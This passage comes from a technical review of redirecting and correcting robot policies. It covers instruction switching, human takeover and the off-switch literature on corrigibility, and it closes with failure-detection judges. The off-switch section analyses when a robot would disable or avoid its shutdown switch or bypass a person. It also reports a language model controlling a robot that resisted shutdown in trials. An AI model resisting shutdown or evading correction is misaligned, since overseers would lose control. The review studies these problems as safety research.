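where *L* is the length of the path to that position, *v* the arm's speed in centimetres per step and *R* the number of steps the stored run still needed from there. At 1.5 centimetres per step, a position 15 centimetres away with 110 steps to go costs 10 + 110 = 120 steps. One 45 centimetres away with 80 steps to go costs 30 + 80 = 110, so Wormhole favours the farther one. The software opens the gripper, lifts the arm, carries it across and lowers it. The unmodified policy then takes over, about two seconds after the switch.

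Wormhole succeeded in 93.1% of the same switches with both policies. It was clearly better than retreating for π0, but for π0.5 the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It also started more smoothly, as the sudden change in commanded movement at the switch was about a fifth as large as with the retreat. In the other LIBERO kitchen, retreating did better at step 20, succeeding 97.9% of the time with π0.5, compared with 70.8% for Wormhole.

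The method's name refers to optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of points. Wormhole uses it to pair the arm's likely next positions with the stored ones. In these tests, going to the nearest stored position worked about as well.

Where the policy took over mattered far more. Across all the methods tested, π0.5 succeeded in 87.7% of trials when it took over within 3 centimetres of the new task's usual approach path, and in 3.4% when it took over more than 15 centimetres away.

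Both methods assume that the gripper can open at any time. When the switch came after the robot had grasped the wrong bowl, the robot dropped it, which LIBERO does not penalise. A kitchen robot would first have to put the bowl down. Wormhole also assumes that the space above the table is clear and that objects stay roughly where they were in the stored runs.

### Steering by the difference between two predictions

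*DERAIL* proposes a method that needs no detour, called counterfactual action steering. At each prediction, the software also asks the policy what it would do under other instructions. It then pushes the arm away from those movements:

*a*_final = *a*_new + *λ* Σ (1/*d*ₕ)(*a*_new − *a*ₕ).

Here *a*_new is the movement predicted for the new instruction, and *a*ₕ is the movement predicted for an interfering task *h*. The distance *d*ₕ is the gripper's average distance from the nearest points on demonstrations of *h*, and *λ* sets the overall strength. Only tasks whose demonstrations pass close to the gripper enter the sum, and the closest ones count most. The method does not change the command to open or close the gripper.

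Suppose the kitchen robot is approaching the bowl when the person asks for the mug, which stands to the left. Write each movement as millimetres to the left and millimetres forward. For "bowl" the policy predicts (0, 10), and for "mug" it predicts (4, 8), which still points largely at the bowl. With *λ* = 0.03 and a distance of 0.06 metres, the weight is 0.03/0.06 = 0.5. The corrected movement is

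(4, 8) + 0.5 × [(4, 8) − (0, 10)] = (4, 8) + (2, −1) = (6, 7).

The arm now heads about 41 degrees to the left instead of 27. But if the policy had predicted (0, 10) for both instructions, the difference would be zero and the arm would continue to the bowl.

Such cases occur, and they probably explain why results for this kind of steering vary so much. In the middle range of the CALVIN test, steering raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6%, but in the latest range success reached only 14.2%. Li and colleagues tried a similar method in their two-bowl test, amplifying the difference between the new and old instructions while the network was generating its movements. It succeeded in 11.2% of trials, and nearly all the successes came at step 12, just after the collapse. By step 20, the two instructions produced almost the same movement, which left little difference to amplify.

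Steering also needs a list of the tasks that might interfere and demonstrations of each. A simpler version uses only the old instruction and a fixed weight. With π0 in the middle CALVIN range, this version reached 35.4%, compared with 45.4% for the full method and 6.7% without steering. Each prediction took about one and a half times as long with the full method.

### Training on changes of mind

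If the demonstrations cause the problem, adding changes of instruction to them should help. To test this, Li and colleagues created demonstrations in which a script moved the arm above the newly requested bowl and the original π0.5 finished the task. They retrained π0.5 on 596 successful episodes, most of which included a switch. With ordinary imitation, the retrained policy followed 87.5% of the switches between steps 12 and 42. A version that passed the instruction to the movements through a single dedicated channel reached 92.1% with improved training data. The method worked less well for π0, which reached 62.5% with ordinary imitation.

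*ReSteer* also generates training data for the states in which a policy responds poorly, and reports an 11% improvement across 18,000 simulated runs. *SwitchVLA* (2025) instead gives the policy both the previous and the current instruction, along with an estimate of whether the gripper is touching something. The policy then predicts whether to carry on, reverse its recent movements or switch to the new goal.

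The table sets the main results side by side. The tests differ in difficulty, so only rows with the same test are directly comparable.

| Remedy | Test | Policy | Success without → with |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Retreat and restart | Two bowls, simulated | π0 | 0.0% → 83.8% |
| Retreat and restart | Two bowls, simulated | π0.5 | 1.2% → 90.0% |
| Wormhole | Two bowls, simulated | π0 | 0.0% → 93.1% |
| Wormhole | Two bowls, simulated | π0.5 | 1.2% → 93.1% |
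| Retraining on switches, dedicated channel | Two bowls, simulated | π0.5 | 1.2% → 92.1% |
| Counterfactual action steering | CALVIN, middle range, simulated | π0.5 | 5.8% → 54.6% |
| Counterfactual action steering | Two coloured blocks, real arm | π0 | 27.5% → 65.0% |

### Redirection on real robots

The last row comes from a small experiment in which the researchers told a real arm to pick up a red or a blue block, then switched the instruction to the other colour after 20 or 30 steps. The arm picked up the correct block in 22 of 80 trials without steering and in 52 of 80 with it. The problem therefore also occurs on a real arm, and steering helps there too, although the arm still failed in about a third of trials. The figures for the black hole, Wormhole and the "remain still" test come from simulation.

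*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also redirects a humanoid robot by having it retreat and restart. The system runs two copies of the same model. One controls the arms while the other listens and can interrupt the first. When a person asks for a different task, the software reverses the robot's stored movements until the robot is back in its initial pose, and the listening copy then starts the new task.

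The robot obeyed all 30 spoken stops and switched tasks in 28 of 30 trials. In the two failed switches, the listening copy treated the new request as conversation and answered without acting. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate for stops could be nearly 10%, and the success rate doesn't measure how far the arms moved before they stopped. The result nevertheless suggests that it is better to have separate software recognise the word "stop" and end the policy's control than to train the policy to obey it. That software can fail too, so the robot still needs a stop that cuts the power.

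### Taking the controls

In a takeover, the person moves the arm directly, so the correction does not depend on how the policy responds to words. In *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), the operator holds down a button to pause the policy, then guides the arm by hand or with a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists to move the gripper. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator squeezes the trigger of a hand-held virtual-reality controller to take control and releases the trigger to give control back.

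Holding a trigger to take over makes it clear who is in control, but when the operator releases it, the policy starts moving the arm again. Releasing an enabling switch stops the robot instead. With a trigger, an operator who is startled by what the policy does and drops the controller therefore returns control to that policy.

The arm can jump when the operator takes control. Suppose the gripper is 40 centimetres from the robot's base and the controller's position corresponds to 55 centimetres. If the software copied the controller's position, the gripper would lurch 15 centimetres as soon as the operator squeezed the trigger. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by aligning the two positions at that moment and then copying only changes in the controller's position. When the operator's hand moves 2 centimetres outwards, the gripper moves from 40 to 42 centimetres.

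A jump can also come from the robot's own controller. Many arms behave as if a spring connected the gripper to a target position. If a table edge stops the gripper 4 centimetres short of its target, and the spring's stiffness is 500 newtons per metre, the gripper pushes on the table with 0.04 × 500 = 20 newtons. If the controller kept the old target after a takeover, the operator would have to work against that force. When the operator takes over, Johannsmeier and Narang reset the target to the arm's measured position, with zero speed and acceleration. They note that this makes the change smoother but does not guarantee a limit on the force.

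In this system, the operator guides the arm by pushing it. The software estimates the push from the joint torques and turns it into motion, while limiting speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The software can't distinguish the operator's push from the resistance of a part the gripper is touching.

On four assembly tasks, the operator made 34 to 64% fewer interventions during training when guiding the robot by hand than when using the SpaceMouse, and the trained policies succeeded about equally often. One trained operator, who knew which method was in use, did all the work. The comparison may not hold for other people or tasks. Johannsmeier and Narang cite a study with 20 participants in which using a gamepad led to shorter movements and lower forces than hand guiding, though programming took longer.

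Handing control back deserves as much care as taking it, because the policy acts from wherever the operator leaves the arm. If the findings on Wormhole carry over to human takeovers, which none of these studies tested, an operator who pulls the gripper a short way from the bowl and lets go may see it return. To redirect the robot to the mug, the operator should first carry the gripper most of the way there. Changing the instruction as well would be sensible, but the gripper's position might matter more.

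### Seeing a movement before the robot makes it

An operator who watches only the arm has to notice an error, decide to act and take control while the arm keeps moving. Jiang and colleagues' system, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), gives the operator a little more time. The operator wears a headset that overlays the policy's predicted movements on the real workspace. Two coloured lines trace the predicted paths of the gripper's fingertips, and the gap between them shows whether the gripper will be open or closed.

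The policy predicts 30 movements at a time and the robot makes 20 per second, so the preview reaches 1.5 seconds ahead. A new prediction replaces it every half second. In one task, the operator saw that the gripper was about to move to a pot without first picking up the carrot that belonged inside, and took over before it moved. The preview keeps updating from the arm's new position during the takeover, so the operator can wait until the policy's next movements look right before returning control. This deals with part of the hand-back problem.

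The researchers tested PHIL on a real arm with four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot on a stove and closing the lid, and putting a lemon in a drawer. They used a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually refining random noise, and a VLA called X-VLA, which they tested on every task except picking up the banana. For each combination of policy, task and number of original demonstrations, an operator recorded five episodes of corrections with the preview and five without. The researchers then retrained the policy and ran it 25 times.

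They compared PHIL with HG-DAgger, an established method in which the operator works without a preview and the policy learns to imitate the corrections. The diffusion policy succeeded in 70.3% of runs after training with PHIL and 44.0% after HG-DAgger, averaged over the tasks and numbers of demonstrations. For X-VLA, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%. These figures measure the policies' performance after retraining, not how often the preview helped an operator prevent an error during a run.

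PHIL also differs from HG-DAgger in its training method. During a takeover, the policy keeps predicting movements that the robot does not carry out. PHIL pairs these rejected predictions with what the robot did instead and trains the policy to prefer the latter. The researchers separated the two changes in a further test of the diffusion policy, using the smallest number of demonstrations for each task:

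| Training method | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation | Without preview | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Imitation | With preview | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Preference | Without preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preference | With preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |

On average, the preview made little difference with imitation but added 23 percentage points with preference training. On the towel, the imitation policy did worse with the preview. Each percentage comes from 25 runs, so a gap of 4 points is a single run, but the gains on the towel and the carrot are too large to dismiss as one run's difference. Most of PHIL's advantage in this test therefore came from combining the preview with preference training. The combination was also sensitive to its data. When the researchers mixed two episodes recorded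 with the preview and three without, preference training fell to between 0% and 20% on every task, while imitation did better than with either kind alone.

The preview had a more consistent effect on how the robots moved. An operator who steps in after an error has to back the arm out of it, and a policy trained on those corrections may back the arm out even when nothing is wrong. The researchers counted these unnecessary recovery movements in 120 successful runs after imitation training on each kind of correction. They found 214 when operators had made the corrections without the preview and 21 when operators had made them with it.

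## Whether a robot that is unsure what people want should accept an override

An emergency stop halts an arm whatever its software computes, unless something has disabled the stop. A robot that chooses actions by estimating the value of their results may compute that disabling the stop is the better choice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the robot's only objective is to get the bowl onto the shelf, a person who switches it off could prevent it from achieving that objective.

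*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot can have a reason not to disable its off switch if it aims to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The proof relies on several premises, and much of the later debate is about what happens when one of them does not hold.

### The off-switch game

Suppose the kitchen robot is about to tip the leftovers in the bowl into the bin. The person probably wants a clean bowl but may be saving the food for dinner. Let *U* be the value to the person of tipping the food out, on a scale where the robot switching itself off counts as 0. The game has these premises:

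- The robot's objective is *U*, the value to the person.
- The robot does not know *U* and has only probabilities for its possible values.
- The person knows *U*, allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if *U* is negative.
- The person's decision is the robot's only further source of information about *U*, and waiting for it costs nothing.
- The game lasts one round.

The robot can act at once without giving the person a say, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the person decide.

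Acting is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* weighted by the robot's probabilities, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person picks the larger of *U* and 0 every time, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0, so the same holds on average:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Deferring is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to a positive *U* and some to a negative one.

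Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.8 (the person wants a clean bowl) and −20 with probability 0.2 (the food was dinner). Acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person lets the robot clean the bowl when they want it clean but stops it from throwing away dinner.

This advantage depends on the link between the person's decision and *U*. If the person decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth half of 4, less than acting is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike. A robot that models the person as a random hazard has a reason to disable the switch, even if its objective is to help them.

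### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a robot that was doing the right thing, or wave through a mistake. If the person errs at rate *e* in both directions, deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*.

This beats acting, which is worth 4, only when *e* is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should not always defer. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for this in its definition of the problem, which requires only that agents respond properly to shutdown requests in specified circumstances.

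A constant error rate probably underestimates people, who take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having the person allow the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a more erratic person. With *β* = 10, the person wrongly stops the useful action 27% of the time but allows the harmful one only 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.4, still more than acting.

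The robot's own confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. If the robot puts the chance that the person wants a clean bowl at 0.99 instead of 0.8, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so acting is better once the person's error rate reaches 2%. A robot that is certain *U* is positive should act if the person might err at all. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same dependence when the robot estimates the person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person is imperfect, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain what the person wants.

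Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its reason to defer but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extended the question from one decision to a long series of orders. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's preferences from the orders and then does what it estimates to be best. The obedient robot can do no better than the orders it receives. If the inferring robot has a correct model of the person and reasons optimally, it does at least as well on average, and better if the person sometimes gives a poor order, but it can only achieve this gain by disobeying.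 In simulations with ten possible actions per step, the inferring robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best choice.

These gains can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the kitchen robot's model covers speed and spills but not noise, and the person tells it to take a slow route because a baby is asleep. Preferences about speed and spills can't explain the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and takes the fast, noisy route. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features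 rather than too few, and to favor obedience for now.

They also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot always obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it computes what it would have done based on that order alone. If the model is adequate, the computed action should nearly always match the order, because some set of preferences explains almost any single order. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did not hurt long-run performance when none were.

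### A wrong model of what people want

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives cases that such a test would miss. ("Incorrigible" means resistant to correction, and CIRL is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) A robot might be unable to tell two of its actions apart, such as lowering a bowl and dropping it. If a person repeatedly orders it to lower the bowl, the robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but it drops the bowl every time once it acts on its own.

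Carey's main example is a sign error in the program. A risky action is worth either +2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth +1. The robot has the correct odds, but in one case in ten the error makes it compute the −50 as +54. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky action is worth either +2 or +54, and takes it whatever the person orders. In 5% of cases the person loses 50 as a result. This is an average loss of 2.5 over all cases, more than the person can gain in the other cases combined.

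Adding a shutdown option does not help. In the off-switch game, a shutdown order is evidence that the action is bad, but the faulty robot computes that the action is good in both cases, so it can only interpret the order as a mistake by the person.

Carey then changes the program so that the robot always shuts down when ordered to. The person can now order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. The average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the game is once again worth playing. But if the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the places where the shutdown order works, it does, and the average is negative again.

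Giving the robot, at shutdown, the reward it expected to receive otherwise might remove its reason for avoiding the button. In Carey's games, this works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as letting the robot reuse the button's parts.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. Carey also says the rest of the system should have no reason to remove or avoid the module. Industrial robots already follow the first recommendation by using separate stop circuits and safety controllers, but a circuit alone can't ensure the second.

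Defenders of the off-switch game can reply that any method fails if engineers implement it wrongly. Carey agrees that some part of the system has to work, but disagrees about how much. The off-switch argument requires a sound model of everything the person might care about, whereas a shutdown module requires a few lines of correct code and a robot that does not interfere with them. Carey expects that researchers could describe a system that combines the two approaches.

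Other results add to the conditions needed for an uncertain robot to accept an override. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a robot might not value learning at all, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an uncertain robot shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the person never requests an unneeded shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed.

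### Robots that can learn in other ways

A robot could also learn what the person wants without letting the person switch it off. In the leftovers example, it might block the switch, watch whether the person comes looking for the food, and then decide. If watching reveals *U* for certain without reducing the payoff, this is worth 8, the same as deferring to a person who never errs and more than the 6.8 from deferring to one who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the person's decision is the only source of information.

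Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer only as long as the person knows something that the robot can't find out otherwise. Once the robot has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason. A robot that foresees this may avoid shutdown from the start, so that it can use what it will learn later.

If the robot estimates *U* correctly, this does little harm, since it overrides people only when they are mistaken. But the robot can only learn preferences that its designers included among the possibilities, and Arbital argues that nobody knows how to specify a set of possibilities that reliably leads to the right estimate. A robot that has learned all it can from a flawed set is confident and wrong, like Carey's robot with the sign error.

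*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that in practice most agents treat their goals as settled, so the off-switch result does not apply to them. It also mentions a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that does not rely on uncertainty. Thornley would design agents with no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they gain nothing by delaying a shutdown.

### When the robot sees what the person cannot

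The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. But a robot with a camera inside a cupboard may know more than the person at the switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that deferring to the person can then be the wrong choice, even if the person reasons perfectly and shares the robot's objective.

In one example, a software assistant has code that deletes some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

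| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A person with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects an average of +2 and agrees, so always asking is worth 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs the older code without asking, because a mistake there loses only 1, and asks only about the newer code. A person who knows this policy can tell that any question is about the newer code, and agrees only if they have version 2.0. This is the best policy, and it averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 while bypassing the person half the time.

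If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial communication can reduce deference. In some games, allowing the assistant one extra message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the person more information can also reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. When the person knows the full number, the assistant stops asking about one of the two kinds of code, and the value rises from 1 to 4/3.

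In all these games the person gains when the assistant acts alone, so acting alone isn't obviously a problem. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff may only approximate what the person cares about, so a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise it may not serve the person. They leave open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

The robots so far work out their best option from what they believe, but a robot that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about off switches. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore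 earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes and gave it the right rewards.

Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. Their first step is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own actions instead of an event in its surroundings. Whether this is enough depends on how the robot learns. Many methods keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and after each step move it towards a target. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, use different targets:

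Q-learning: *r* + *γ* maxₐ′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*ₙₑₓₜ)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ the new situation and *γ* a factor that discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whatever the robot does next. Sarsa uses the action the robot takes next, even if a person forces that action on it.

When the warehouse robot steps outside and the person shuts it down, Q-learning still values going outside as if the robot could go on to carry a box. Sarsa includes the forced shutdown in its estimate, so the estimated value of going outside falls. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by replacing the forced action in its update target with one the robot's own policy would have chosen.

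The proof assumes a finite number of situations and a robot that keeps trying every action in each of them. If a person interrupted the robot every time it went outside, it could never learn what happens there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let an interruption take effect only with some probability, which rises towards 1. One schedule that satisfies their proof sets the probability at step *t* to 1 − 1/log *t*. After a million steps, the robot would still ignore about 7% of attempts to interrupt it. That may be acceptable for calling a robot in from the rain, but not for an emergency stop, which has to work the first time.

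Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can be repaired this way, and named policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, as a doubtful case. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists policy gradient, a widely used policy search method, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. Safe interruptibility also does not make a robot help interruptions go smoothly. If someone switches the kitchen robot off every night at two, it should put the bowl down beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that planned interruptions like this may need a completely different solution.

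### Policies that compute no such values

A VLA trained only to imitate demonstrations doesn't estimate *U*, assign probabilities to what the person wants, or compare acting with deferring. We therefore can't use the off-switch result or the objections to it to predict whether such a model will accept or resist an override. When the policies that Li and colleagues tested continued the old task after a new instruction, they had not calculated that the old task was worth more.

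Such a policy can be unsure which action to take, which is different from being unsure what the person wants. It may give similar probabilities to grasping the bowl by the left rim and by the right rim. The person may not care which, so this uncertainty is of little use in deciding whether the robot should defer. The policy may also predict only one movement, towards the bin, when the person wants to keep the food.

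Engineers could make the comparison outside the policy, for example in a separate layer like the one Qin and colleagues describe, which can pass a decision to a person. That layer would need probabilities for what the person wants, values for the outcomes, and an estimate of the burden of interrupting the person, which the off-switch game sets at zero. According to the theory, engineers should check whether the layer is overconfident or its list of possible wishes is incomplete. Either fault will make it defer too rarely, and it won't detect this from its own estimates.

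Interruptions can also distort imitation training. Suppose operators take over whenever the arm reaches across the stove, and the team deletes those episodes before retraining. The new policy then has few examples of what to do near the stove. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes is likely to introduce its own bias. If the team later trains the policy by trial and error, it also has to decide, as in the warehouse example, whether a takeover counts as a low reward.

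Some robots combine a learned policy with a language model that plans the task. Such a planner may resist a shutdown even if it does not explicitly calculate *U*. In Palisade Research's 2026 demonstration, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model running a robot resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Carey's advice also applies to these robots: the stop should work independently of the planner, and the planner should be unable to change it.

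## Checking whether a step had its intended effect

A robot can ask for help with a failed step only if it notices the failure. The most direct way to notice is to check the skill's postcondition, which is what should be true after the skill succeeds. When the skill ends, software checks the postcondition against the sensor data and classifies it as met, unmet or uncertain.

A postcondition often has several parts. After "pick up the bowl", for example, the gripper must be holding something, that thing must be the bowl, and the bowl must be off the table. The whole postcondition is met if every part is met, and unmet if any part is unmet. If no part is unmet but at least one is uncertain, the whole postcondition is uncertain.

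Suppose the kitchen robot closes its gripper, lifts its arm and then takes three readings: the gap between its fingers, the force of their grip, and a camera image. The bowl's rim is 5 millimetres thick, and the gripper squeezes with 10 newtons.

| What happened | Gap | Force | Camera image | Correct verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| The gripper holds the bowl | 5 mm | 10 N | Bowl in the gripper | Met |
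| The gripper closed on nothing | 0 mm | 10 N | Bowl on the table | Unmet |
| The gripper closed on nothing in front of the bowl | 0 mm | 10 N | Bowl seems to be in the gripper | Unmet |
| The gripper holds the mug | 5 mm | 10 N | Mug in the gripper | Unmet |
| The gripper holds the bowl, but the arm blocks the camera | 5 mm | 10 N | Gripper hidden | Uncertain |

The force is the same in every row, because fingers that close on nothing press against each other. The gap shows whether the gripper is empty, but it can't distinguish the bowl from a mug with an equally thick rim. The image identifies the object, but in the third row the bowl is behind the gripper and only looks held. The robot needs both the gap and the image to get all five verdicts right. Even then, it can't tell from the verdict "unmet" why the grasp failed.

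Without such a check, the gripper can close on empty air while every layer of the software signals success, as *PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes. Placing an object needs a separate check. The one in *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026) can cover whether the surface supports the object, the object is in the right position, the gripper has let go and moved clear, and the object stays put over several observations.

### From Shakey to behaviour trees

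Checking the effects of steps is about as old as planning with written skills. Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, had an execution monitor called PLANEX. It stored each plan in a table that listed the facts each step needed and the earlier steps that supplied them. PLANEX used the table to determine what had to be true at any point for the rest of the plan to succeed. After each step, it looked for the latest point in the plan whose conditions held and continued from there. Shakey could therefore repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary.

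Behaviour trees build checks on each step into the structure of a robot's program. The software runs through a tree of conditions and skills many times a second, and each part returns "success", "failure" or "running". A typical branch tests whether the gripper is holding the bowl and runs "pick up the bowl" only if it isn't. If the bowl slips out on the way to the shelf, the test fails on the next pass and the robot tries to pick it up again.

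In both cases a programmer had to supply the test. Newer systems train or prompt a model to judge from images whether a condition holds. *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (Mitrevski, Ramirez-Amaro and Dean, 2026) describes one called ConditionNET, which learns to recognise the preconditions and effects of skills in a behaviour tree and starts a recovery when they are missing. *PLanAR* (2026) checks preconditions before each action, then takes new images to check the effects.

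### A judge that sees only a claim and two sets of images

*FEIJOA* uses a language model to choose skills for Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. For some skills, the robot's own measurements are enough to check whether they worked. Gripper feedback is evidence that the robot is holding something, and its base position shows where it has driven to. The system uses a judge to check effects that have to be seen, such as placing an object or wiping a whiteboard.

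When the skill ends, the software states the skill's intended effect as a claim, such as "the bowl is on the shelf". It sends the claim, with images from before and after the attempt, to a separate vision-language model. The software does not give this model the plan or the first model's reasoning. The second model returns "success", "failure" or "uncertain", with a justification and sometimes a suggested correction. The first model then selects the robot's next action.

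To test whether the verdict helps, the researchers took 20 placing and wiping steps that had failed on the real robot. They reconstructed the information the first model had after each step and had it choose again. When it received only text about the skill's status, it marked the failed step as done in 9 of the 20 cases. Adding the before-and-after images reduced this to 6 cases, and adding the judge's verdict as well reduced it to 2. The images contained much of the evidence, but the model used it better when it also had another model's answer to a direct question about them.

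The researchers took these 20 steps from the judge's failure verdicts and confirmed the failures by hand. The test therefore measures how much a correct verdict helps, but not how many failures the judge misses. Because the judge had reported a failure at all 20 steps, the first model moved on despite such a report in the last two cases.

### A contract for each skill

If a bowl slips at the start of a robot's long walk to a shelf, a check at the end of the skill detects the problem late. *FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks skills while they are running. Its system controls a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation.

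Before the robot performs each physical skill, a planning model writes a contract that lists the skill's preconditions, success condition and failure conditions. For "pick up the box", success might mean that both hands hold the box above the table, and failure might mean that the box falls or the robot lifts a different one. The software then saves images from three cameras as a baseline.

About once a second, a monitoring model receives the contract, the baseline images, three current images and a summary of measured changes, such as how far the box has moved and which contacts have begun or ended. It outputs "in progress", "success" or "failure". If the output is "failure", the skill stops and the evidence goes to a model that plans a recovery. "Success" counts only once the skill has ended and a final check confirms it.

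The researchers tested the monitor alone. A person steered the simulated robot through 50 failed and 50 successful attempts:

| Test | Failures caught | Successes accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grasping a box | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Holding a box without dropping it | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Approaching a box without touching it | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Grasping the red box, not the blue one | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
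| Placing a box on the right pad | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 48 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The errors came from scenes where contact was hard to see. The monitor wrongly reported three collisions because the robot's hands looked close to the box, and one failed placement because the box still seemed to be in its hands. It also returned "in progress" for two failed grasps after the skill had ended. The monitor has no "uncertain" verdict, which might have suited some of these cases better.

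False alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms in a kitchen where most steps succeed. Suppose that 10 of every 100 skills fail. At the rates in the table, the monitor would catch nine or ten of the failures and raise about seven false alarms in the other 90 skills. Roughly four alarms in ten would be false, so a robot that called a person after every alarm would often do so unnecessarily. The researchers have not yet evaluated the full system, including recovery.

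### How reliable the judges are elsewhere

Five tests in one simulator are limited evidence that a judge is reliable. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Three quarters of the failures were not staged. The researchers gave 13 models the instruction and the recording of each attempt and asked whether the robot had succeeded.

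*FailBench* measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures a model catches and the share of successes it accepts. A model that guesses at random scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The *FRAMES* monitor scored 0.94 by the same measure, but it had three camera views, baseline images and contact data from the simulator, while most of the *FailBench* recordings came from one fixed camera.

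The models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on whether two things had touched or joined. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer that the robot had succeeded. This is the worse error for a robot that is supposed to ask for help, because it won't ask if a failure is missed.

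Five of the 13 models had been trained specifically to detect robot failures, and all five did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Longer reasoning didn't remove the bias towards success either. Cropping the images to the area that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by only about two percentage points.

### Agents that declare a failed task complete

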